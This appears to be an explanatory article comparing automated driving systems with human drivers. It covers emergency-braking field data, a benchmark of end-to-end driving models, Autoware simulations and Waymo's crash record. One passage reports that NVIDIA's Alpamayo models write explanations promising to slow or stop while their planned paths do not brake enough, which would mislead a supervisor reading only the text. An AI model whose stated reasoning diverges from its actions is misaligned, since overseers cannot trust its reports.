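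Low latency matters most when the hazard appears suddenly. If a pedestrian steps out 1.2 seconds ahead of the car in the example, the system can barely stop in time. A driver who needs 0.7 seconds to react would hit the pedestrian at about 41 kilometres an hour, even if the brakes took hold at once, and one who needs 1.25 seconds would not have begun to brake before impact. A warning would not help either, because a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would need it 2.7 seconds, or 43 metres, before the collision in order to stop.

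### Rear-end crashes fell by about half

The largest field study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US road safety regulator pool their data. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, 2025) combines carmakers' records of each vehicle's equipment with police crash reports. The data cover 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) by MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership. Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes* adds that the vehicles belonged to 168 models, the police reports came from 16 states, and the analysis used about 2.1 million of the crashes.

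Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49% across all model years. The Brake Report notes that the reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models. The crashes that AEB failed to prevent therefore fell by one-ninth, from 54% to 48% of the number expected without it. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study found a similar effect for pickup trucks. According to FI Magazine, AEB cut their rear-end crashes by 43% per registered vehicle year, based on police reports from 25 states between 2017 and 2020.

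Drivers were not assigned AEB at random. Those who bought cars with it may have driven more carefully, and their cars may have had other safety equipment. Statistical adjustment can remove only part of these differences. Carmakers also have an interest in the result, although MITRE runs the partnership as an independent third party. Still, the effect is large and a separate study found a similar one, so careful buyers are unlikely to be the only cause.

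The 49% figure comes from comparing drivers who have automatic braking as a backup with drivers who don't, so it doesn't show that the system brakes better than an attentive person.

Pedestrian AEB reduced crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists, by only 9%. Differences in how cars and pedestrians appear and move probably explain some of the gap. A driver usually follows another car for some time before it becomes a danger, and both cars travel in the same direction. A pedestrian is smaller, can enter the road only a second or two before a collision, and may stop or turn back halfway across.

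Crash reductions are also a poor measure of false alarms. Needless braking normally leads to no police report. If it does cause a crash, the AEB car is the one in front, so the crash is not counted among those in which an AEB car ran into another vehicle.

### Putting a pedestrian into a recorded scene

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns camera images into a planned path for the next few seconds. Unlike AEB, it has no threshold that engineers can inspect and change. It learns mainly by imitating recordings of human driving. Some recent models start from a network already trained on images and text (vision-language-action models), and others start from one trained to generate video (world-action models). Their developers hope that the general knowledge from this earlier training will help with events that are rare in driving data.

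In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested that hope on four vision-language-action models and two world-action models. They used 3,228 real scenes from NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark, and 1,045 from a dataset published by NVIDIA, with cars travelling at 5 to 40 kilometres an hour. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian and a stationary car into each scene, one at a time.

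The team placed the object where the recording of each drive showed the front bumper 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later, so a car that drove on as recorded would hit it. They drew the object and its shadow into every edited camera view and the preceding images, and changed no other pixels. A model planned a path for the original and edited versions of each scene with the same random seed, so only the object could cause a difference between the two plans.

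Theodoridis and colleagues used three measures:

- The safety improvement compares the share of safe plans with and without the object in view. A safe plan has no collision for which the car is at fault and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stays on the drivable road. The team scored both plans as if the object were there, because some plans miss it by luck.
- The change in contact speed shows whether the model at least slowed down before a collision.
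- The invariance rate is the share of plans that barely changed when the object appeared, and so picks out cases in which the model ignored it.

The table gives the share of safe plans when the object was 2 seconds away, the easiest distance.

| Model and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA scenes | 37.8% | 38.0% | 27.4% |
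| Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA scenes | 36.2% | 18.1% | 27.2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | 14.6% | 22.7% | 32.5% |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | 18.9% | 23.5% | 32.6% |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | 0.3% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.4% |

Alpamayo 1.5 achieved the best result, with a standing pedestrian, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. If the model had not seen the pedestrian, 2.3% of its plans would have been safe by chance, so its reaction raised the share of safe plans by 35.7 percentage points. AutoVLA often did not react. With a crossing pedestrian in view, 34.9% of its plans shifted by less than 5 centimetres on average.

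Stopping was possible in all but some of the half-second cases, and excluding the impossible ones barely changed the results. At a steady 40 kilometres an hour, the top of the range, a car can stop for an object 2 seconds away by braking at 2.8 metres per second squared, about a third of what a dry road allows. Slow reactions can't explain the failures, because the benchmark counts no delay and a plan can start braking immediately.

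A more serious objection is that the models might have dismissed the inserted objects as glitches in the picture. However, a standard object detector found the object in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images. Three of the models also failed with real vehicles in unedited pictures. For this test, the team selected 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed and past movement that the models received as input. None of the three produced a safe plan with one second or less to go. At 1.5 seconds, when gentle to moderate braking would have been enough, at most 1% of plans were safe.

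The benchmark did not test human drivers, but reaction times measured elsewhere allow a rough comparison. If an object first appeared 2 seconds ahead of a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, a driver who reacted in 0.73 seconds, like the young drivers in the simulator study, could stop in time by braking at 4.4 metres per second squared, but one who took 1.5 seconds could not. A concentrating driver would therefore avoid many of the collisions in the models' planned paths, while a surprised driver would fail to avoid a good share of them.

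The results also do not give a crash rate for cars on the road. A real car makes a new plan many times a second, so a model that reacted too weakly at first might brake harder a moment later, and the benchmark does not capture that correction. All six are openly available research models, and a manufacturer could add a separate AEB system that overrides them.

### Recognising the hazard but driving on

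NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models write a short explanation before planning a path. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian, in the vast majority of cases the explanation mentioned the pedestrian and changed to an instruction to slow down or stop. In most cases, the planned path still did not slow the car enough. The models had detected the hazard and produced a sensible instruction, but it had too little influence on the part of the network that plans the movement.

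The models had a different weakness with stationary cars, which they usually failed to recognize as stopped. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 most often wrote that it should keep its distance, as if the other car were moving. The team suspects that the training data led the models to expect cars ahead to be in motion.

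To test whether the explanation affected the driving, the team replaced it with text of their own. When the new text was an order to stop immediately, the share of collision-free plans from Alpamayo 1.5 rose by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but the model still collided more than half the time. None of the replacement texts changed the result for Alpamayo 2 by more than 2.6 points. In 300 ordinary scenes, hiding the explanation from the planning part moved the path by an average of 0.89 metres for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.55 metres for Alpamayo 2. The written reasoning affects the driving, but too weakly to make a car stop reliably. A supervisor who read only the text would often believe that the car was about to brake.

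Training on ordinary driving may widen this gap. ReCogDrive is available in versions from three successive training stages, which scored 84.1, 86.5 and 90.8 on the standard NAVSIM test. Their safety improvement for stationary cars, measured below 20 kilometres an hour with the car 2 seconds away, fell from 10.4 percentage points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The first two versions also differ in the part that produces the path, so training alone may not explain the larger drop. SimWAM showed the same pattern between its two stages. Hard braking is so rare in ordinary driving that a model can improve its average score while getting worse at it.

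### What a short retraining changed

Theodoridis and colleagues then tried to train ReCogDrive to brake. Reinforcement learning looked unpromising because it can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces. They ran the model 32 times on each of 300 hazardous scenes, and the rewards would have strengthened a safe plan in only 1.3% of the scenes.

Instead, they created the correct answers themselves. For each of 11,742 hazardous examples, they kept the recorded route but calculated the steady braking needed to stop one metre short of the object, up to a limit of 8 metres per second squared. They added an equal number of harmless examples with the object four metres to the side, so that the model would not learn to brake for every inserted object. Ordinary scenes made up the remaining third of each training round. The retraining took only 276 small updates and changed only the part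 of the network that produces the path, leaving the part that interprets the images as it was.

| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Safety improvement with inserted people and cars | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Safety improvement with inserted animals | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe plans with real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Score for ordinary driving | 86.2 | 86.0 |

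The figures average all four distances, including half-second cases in which no car could have stopped. The retraining examples contained no animals, so the model had learned something more general than braking for the objects in those examples. This suggests that the unchanged part of the network already encoded whether the road ahead was blocked, and that the model mainly lacked training in acting on that information. The retrained model still failed in nearly half of the scenes with real stationary vehicles.

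On the original scenes, which had no inserted object, the retrained model planned to travel at least 20% less distance than before in only 0.9% of cases, and it never braked harder than 4.5 metres per second squared. The gain therefore did not come from braking at everything. A car makes many plans on every trip, though, so even this low rate per plan could cause needless slowdowns. Only a driving test could show how often passengers would notice them.

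### Perfect information, late braking

Modular driving systems, like end-to-end models, can recognise a hazard without acting on it. Autoware.Universe is an open-source system with this more traditional design, in which separate modules handle perception, prediction and planning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested it in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track. They bypassed the perception module and gave the software the exact position of every other road user, so it could not miss anyone.

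The main test covered 14 situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. For nearly all of them, Liu and colleagues calculated the gentlest manoeuvre, usually the least braking, that would avoid a collision in each possible case, and compared it with what human drivers do in recorded traffic. They excluded cases that needed only a routine response and cases where avoiding a collision was physically impossible. From the rest they drew 783 cases, giving extra weight to difficult ones, and ran each three times. The collision rates below therefore apply to deliberately demanding runs and do not directly measure how often the software would crash in normal traffic.

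| Situation | Runs with a collision | What Autoware did |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 78 of 99 | Braked late and usually too gently, when it braked |
| Oncoming car strays into the lane | 109 of 153 | Never steered aside |
| Oncoming car turns left across its path | 165 of 297 | Often drove on for about 2 seconds before braking |
| Another car enters the roundabout | 102 of 222 | Usually reacted in time but barely braked |
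| Autoware turns right into crossing traffic | 36 of 111 | Braked gently, then hard just before contact |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 0 of 150 | Braked in every run |

Autoware passed six of the 14 situations, where passing meant having no collision in any run. The clearest comparison is between the two pedestrian tests, one at a crosswalk and one elsewhere. In both, the car approached at 5 metres per second (18 kilometres an hour) and had exact information about the pedestrian's position. At the crosswalk, it began braking within 0.6 to 1.5 seconds. Elsewhere, it took between 1.0 and 3.1 seconds in the runs where its response could be timed. The individual cases differed, but Liu and colleagues graded both sets on the same scale of required braking. The software seems to have responded much better to pedestrians at a crosswalk marked on the map.

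Away from a crosswalk, it hit some pedestrians who stepped out more than 20 metres ahead. The farthest was 23.7 metres away. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled 7.5 metres before braking, and could have stopped in the remaining distance by braking at less than 1 metre per second squared, which a passenger would hardly notice.

A machine can also react more slowly than a person. In 102 of the collisions with a left-turning car, Autoware had at least 1.85 seconds left when the other car began its turn. It never braked in 23 of these runs and took a median of 2.3 seconds to start braking in the other 79. Calculating a response took far less time than that. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason in their roundabout tests, where the software tended to rely on its right of way and respond only once another car had entered its path. If that is the cause, faster processing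 would not fix the delay.

At roundabouts, it reacted within 1.5 seconds in 82 of the 102 collisions, at least as fast as a surprised human driver. But in 96 of the 102, it braked at an average of no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. Most of these runs would have scored well on a test of reaction time alone.

Autoware also stopped when it should have kept going. In one simulated drive, it had a green light for a left turn but halted in the junction and blocked traffic, because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive straight through. Its prediction module did not account for traffic lights. Raising a detection threshold would not have prevented this false alarm, because the sensor data was perfect.

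In a second test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues made dangerous manoeuvres by other drivers more common than in real life, then gave the resulting crashes less weight to correct for this. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, against 3.00 per million miles for human drivers in Michigan. This may overstate the difference, because the simulation counted minor bumps that official records tend to leave out, but a thousandfold gap is far too large for missing bumps to explain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

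The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 with the company's Full Self-Driving software on the real track, where it had to rely on its own cameras. It faced five cases of a dummy car turning left across its path and five of a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk, all at about 20 miles an hour. It stopped in time in all ten, which is better than Autoware did in the same two situations, even though the Tesla's sensing task was harder. But ten cases are too few to establish a low failure rate, because a car that failed one case in ten would still pass all of them about a third of the time.

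## Robotaxis: the crash record against human drivers

Hundreds of millions of miles on public roads are enough to establish a low failure rate, at least for common kinds of crash. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for researchers to calculate how often its driverless cars crash. Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar streets, and independent researchers found nearly the same reduction with a different method. Fast reactions probably explain only part of the reduction, because the human average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted.

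### 271 million miles without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to the company's safety data. The cars can request advice from a remote worker in unusual situations. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

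Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even with a generous allowance for chance, the reduction is at least 85%. The count could still rise, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity, and it cannot always get the report in time.

The raw count of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Waymo also put many more cars on the road there in that time, so the rise does not mean that each mile became more dangerous. Most of the crashes were minor. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its crashes across all cities, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

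The reduction varies widely with the type of crash. The table covers the main types that caused an injury.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
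| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Following on from another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo's smallest improvement over human drivers was in front-to-rear crashes. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. These figures include crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle in front and those in which another driver hit it from behind. Automatic emergency braking also roughly halved front-to-rear crashes, but that result covers only cars that hit the vehicle in front, so it is not comparable with Waymo's.

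### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

No one records every human crash, so Waymo estimates the human rate from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company's crash rate should be compared with the second figure, because the company divides its crashes by the miles of its own cars alone. If it were compared with the first, a robotaxi that drove exactly like the average person would appear to crash about 74% more often.

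Waymo next raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, for which it has no good estimate of underreporting. If some of those crashes also go unreported, these comparisons understate Waymo's advantage.

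Waymo also weights the benchmark by location, because some streets are more dangerous than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, the city's average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with a human benchmark of 5.2. Waymo makes this adjustment for many small areas of each city.

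The benchmark covers only surface streets, so it cannot support claims about freeways. California has since banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after a string of incidents, and Waymo has suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. The cities in the comparison also have little snow, so the results do not apply to winter driving.

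Waymo does not adjust these figures for the time of day, because the official mileage data are annual averages. People generally crash more often per mile late at night, so a robotaxi service with many late-night trips would face more risk than the benchmark accounts for. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes two newer Waymo studies of how time and location affect human crash rates.

### An independent count

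Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding an estimate of them to the human total. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, instead removed minor crashes from the robotaxi total in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Until 2025, federal rules required operators to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. The researchers read the descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept doubtful cases in the robotaxi total.

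Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The results for individual cities look quite different from Waymo's.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles, cars and human benchmark | Difference | IIHS: police-reportable crashes per million miles, Waymo cars and human drivers | Difference |
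|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 and 1.95 | −71% | 1.10 and 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 and 6.71 | −90% | 1.56 and 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 and 2.49 | −65% | 1.16 and 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 and 3.25 | −84% | 3.60 and 3.48 | +4% |
| All cities (Waymo's total includes Atlanta) | 0.67 and 3.77 | −82% | 1.28 and 4.06 | −68% |

The overall figures differ mainly because Waymo's covers injury crashes, while the one from Teoh and colleagues covers all crashes serious enough to report to the police. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's. They did not know whether anyone was hurt in seven of the 64 crashes. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would be about 72%.

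San Francisco is Waymo's best city in one comparison and a mediocre one in the other because the human benchmarks differ. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers there. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise this to about 1.9, still far below Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. The same calculation comes within about 2% of Waymo's benchmark in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so the correction doesn't explain the gap in San Francisco. The likely cause is location, since Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city itself, while the IIHS figure of 1.27 covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, with no weighting.

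Waymo's choice is reasonable, because its cars did not drive in most of those places. But the 90% reduction depends heavily on the weighting. With a human rate of 1.9 instead of 6.71, Waymo's cars would have had about 64% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The IIHS result for that city is also uncertain, because 25 crashes are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 4% to 58%.

Waymo's Austin result is very weak evidence because it rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance, so Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than theirs, but with one crash fewer it would have been 48% lower. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in the city by June 2026, so its more recent Austin figure is much better evidence.

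The IIHS data also help to explain why front-to-rear crashes improved least. Quick braking can keep a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, but it can't stop an inattentive driver from hitting the car from behind. In two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Per mile, they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended only 40% less often than human-driven cars, and that difference could be due to chance.

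### Judgement calls, empty cars and a low bar

Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* is sceptical of how Teoh and colleagues filtered the crashes. Before filtering, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate for police-reported crashes. The researchers judged 308 of them too minor to count, and they acknowledge that this judgement was subjective.

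However, the team would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 of Waymo's 308 excluded crashes, or 45%, for Waymo's rate to equal the human one. An independent check suggests a smaller error, because the reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes the team excluded across all companies. If the same share of Waymo's 308 belonged in the count, its rate would still be about 44% below the human one. The study is not wholly independent, since it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, and two of its authors had previously worked with Waymo researchers to write guidelines for such comparisons.

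Another objection is that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, the car was empty. No one was reported hurt in 25 of those 31, compared with 18 of the 33 with passengers. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with passengers, and if every crash of unknown severity were counted as an injury, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 61% below the human rate. Waymo replies that its own figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags inflate whether or not a car is occupied. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%, so empty seats can explain only a small part of the difference.

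CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) argues that robotaxis should be compared with newer cars, which have better driver assistance. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo made this comparison using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Injury claims were 90% lower for Waymo than for cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% lower than for cars of all ages. The cars' age made little difference, although cars sold since 2021 may have better systems.

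Electrek stresses that the 68% figure is relative to an average human driver, and Teoh and colleagues add that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo responds that the average is the right comparison because it wants to measure how its cars change current safety. It also lacks the data for a stricter comparison, because no one knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

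Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. For example, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Waymo's failures around school buses led NHTSA to open a recall query in November 2026.

### How much of the advantage is reaction speed?

The types of crash suggest that steady, lawful driving matters a lot. The largest reduction, 97%, is in single-vehicle crashes. Many of these happen because a driver takes a bend too fast or falls asleep, and avoiding them doesn't require quick reactions. Waymo's cars were standing still before 28 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, so faster braking could not have prevented those.

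Isolating reaction speed requires comparing robotaxis with an attentive driver, such as NIEON, Waymo's model of a sober person watching the road. Waymo (2022) introduced the model and a framework for timing responses when a crash is imminent. The modelled driver, who is more consistent than any real person, reacts once another road user's behaviour becomes surprising and then tries to avoid the collision.

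*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested this model and Waymo's software in computer reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, part of Waymo's service area near Phoenix. The software or the model took the place of a driver who had to respond to another road user's dangerous move. In 16 cases, the simulated car entered a conflict, meaning that two road users would collide unless at least one of them acted.

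Waymo's software avoided a collision in 12 of the 16 conflicts and the modelled driver in 10. The modelled driver also made five of its six collisions less severe. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, against 84% for the modelled driver. An attentive person would therefore have prevented most of the harm, and the software's better last-moment response removed a little over half of the remaining risk. The evidence is limited, because the software's lead in avoided crashes comes from only two conflicts, and Waymo's researchers built both the software and the benchmark.

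Scanlon and colleagues explain that the modelled driver starts from whatever speed and position Waymo's software had chosen before the conflict. This isolates the last-moment response, but it also gives the modelled driver the benefit of any earlier caution by the software. The study therefore cannot show how often an attentive person would have got into the same conflicts.

Waymo reports that in an earlier simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, but only 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The driver who starts the conflict can prevent the crash without reacting quickly, by not speeding or running a red light. Together with the results by crash type, this suggests that Waymo's low crash rate comes more from avoiding bad driving than from reacting fast, although no study has measured exactly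 how much each contributes.

### The Santa Monica collision

A fast reaction did matter on the morning of 23 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents. The child got out of a car in a line of stopped traffic and ran across the road, between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

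Waymo said in a statement quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California* that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles an hour before hitting her. It said a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour, a figure that comes from what it calls a peer-reviewed model (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*). The NTSB has confirmed the car's initial speed but has not given its speed at impact.

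Waymo's figures imply a difference in reaction time. Suppose that the car and the modelled driver both brake at a constant 8 metres per second squared, about the limit on a dry road. The distance needed to slow from one speed to another is the difference between the squares of the two speeds, divided by twice the braking rate. The three speeds are 7.60, 2.68 and 6.26 metres per second.

- From 17 to 6 miles an hour: (7.60² − 2.68²) / 16 = 3.2 metres
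- From 17 to 14 miles an hour: (7.60² − 6.26²) / 16 = 1.2 metres

The car must therefore have started braking 2.0 metres, or 0.26 seconds at 17 miles an hour, before the modelled driver would have. The lead would be shorter if the modelled driver also braked more gently.

A quarter of a second made a large difference to the impact, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. At 6 miles an hour, a car has 18% of the kinetic energy it has at 14.

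One objection is that a more careful driver might already have been going more slowly, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. The car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour, which reduced the square of its speed by 253 (from 289 to 36). Stopping from 15 miles an hour requires a reduction of only 225. With the same braking and latency, the car would therefore have stopped before reaching the child if it had been going 15 miles an hour when she appeared at the same distance.

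A human driver could also have roughly made up for reacting a quarter of a second later than Waymo by driving 3 miles an hour slower. By the same method, a modelled driver who was going 14 miles an hour and took 0.73 seconds to react, like the young drivers who faced an unexpected animal in a simulator, would have hit the child at about 5 miles an hour. At an initial speed of 13 miles an hour, the driver would have stopped in time.

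The speed limit was 25 miles an hour where the crash happened, but a 15-mile-an-hour zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car had probably been speeding moments before, but it could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 miles an hour in the roughly 9 metres between the end of the slower zone and the point where it braked. Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, points out that many people exceed the limit in school zones, while Waymo's cars obey it. The car could therefore have done better than the average driver but worse than a careful one.

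NIEON copies the car's speed before the conflict, so it cannot show whether the car should have slowed down earlier. In 2026, Waymo introduced a successor developed with Delft University of Technology, called the Reference Driver (ReD). NIEON mainly models when a person would react. ReD also updates its estimates of what other people might do and selects whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can slow down before a conflict begins, so a simulation could test how fast it would have driven past the line of stopped cars. The result would still depend on how cautious Waymo and its partners had made ReD.

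NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school at drop-off time "exercised appropriate caution", including whether it kept to the speed limit (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Waymo has answered the agency's questions about how its cars identify school zones and choose a speed there, but the answers are blank in the public copy. The NTSB is investigating separately and has not yet determined the probable cause.

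### What the mileage can show about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes far more miles. If a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n fatal crashes per mile for its true rate, with 95% confidence. At a true rate of r fatal crashes per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one fatal crash more than 95% of the time.

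The IIHS study recorded no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on Waymo's rate is 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's true rate could therefore have been almost three times the human rate. A fleet with the human rate would have about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles.

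Waymo cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a crash in San Francisco involving an empty Waymo car and at least five other vehicles killed one person. Later that year in Arizona, a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo car and being thrown into the road. The L.A. Times reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either crash, but both belong in the comparison because the human figure also includes drivers who were not at fault. If Waymo had had no fatal crashes over 271 million miles, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate would have been 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate, which would have been strong evidence of an advantage over human drivers.

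Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by June 2026, compared with about six expected at the human rate. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.1 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate of 2.2. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistical conclusion about deaths. If its cars continued at a third of the human rate, the difference would become clear after roughly 410 million miles. This estimate uses the unweighted IIHS figure, so a benchmark adjusted for location could change it.

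The low rate of serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely but does not prove it, because fatal crashes may involve a different mix of speeds and road users. Another crash involving a Waymo car killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered by the data, and again Waymo did not appear to be at fault. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a November crash in Phoenix between two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries. There have been so few deaths that one more would raise the estimated rate by half.

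Counting only the crashes that a driver caused would require a different human benchmark. Waymo apparently caused neither of the two deaths in its 271 million miles, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of causing fatal crashes at 1.1 per 100 million miles. If human drivers caused half of the fatal crashes they were involved in (an illustrative assumption), their rate would also be 1.1. Even this comparison, the most favourable to Waymo, would barely distinguish it from the average driver.

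### Tesla and Zoox

Waymo's results do not apply to other companies. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) also describes this gap. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also lists 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Some of these crashes happened while a human was supervising. Zoox's record would be good if its 10 crashes happened over 10 million miles, but terrible if they happened over 1 million. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately.

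Zoox began offering public rides only in 2025, and Tesla started its Austin service that year with human supervisors in the cars. Electrek put Tesla's total without supervision at about 380,000 miles in July 2026. Even if Tesla had had no police-reportable crashes in that distance, the 95% upper limit on its true rate would be about 7.9 per million miles by the rule of three, more than twice the human rate in Austin. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have no such crashes over that distance about 27% of the time. As of October 2026, Tesla's Austin service also closed at 11 p.m., so a fair human benchmark should exclude the late-night hours, when crash rates are generally higher.

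## Robotaxis at school buses, road closures and floods

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets, but they have repeatedly mishandled situations that a careful driver manages. They passed school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, drove into closed freeway lanes and entered floodwater. Faster reactions would rarely have helped, because many of the cars had slowed or stopped before making the mistake, and others had driven past signs or cones. Few of the incidents caused a collision, but Waymo issued five recalls over such faults between December 2025 and November 2026.

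### Passing stopped school buses

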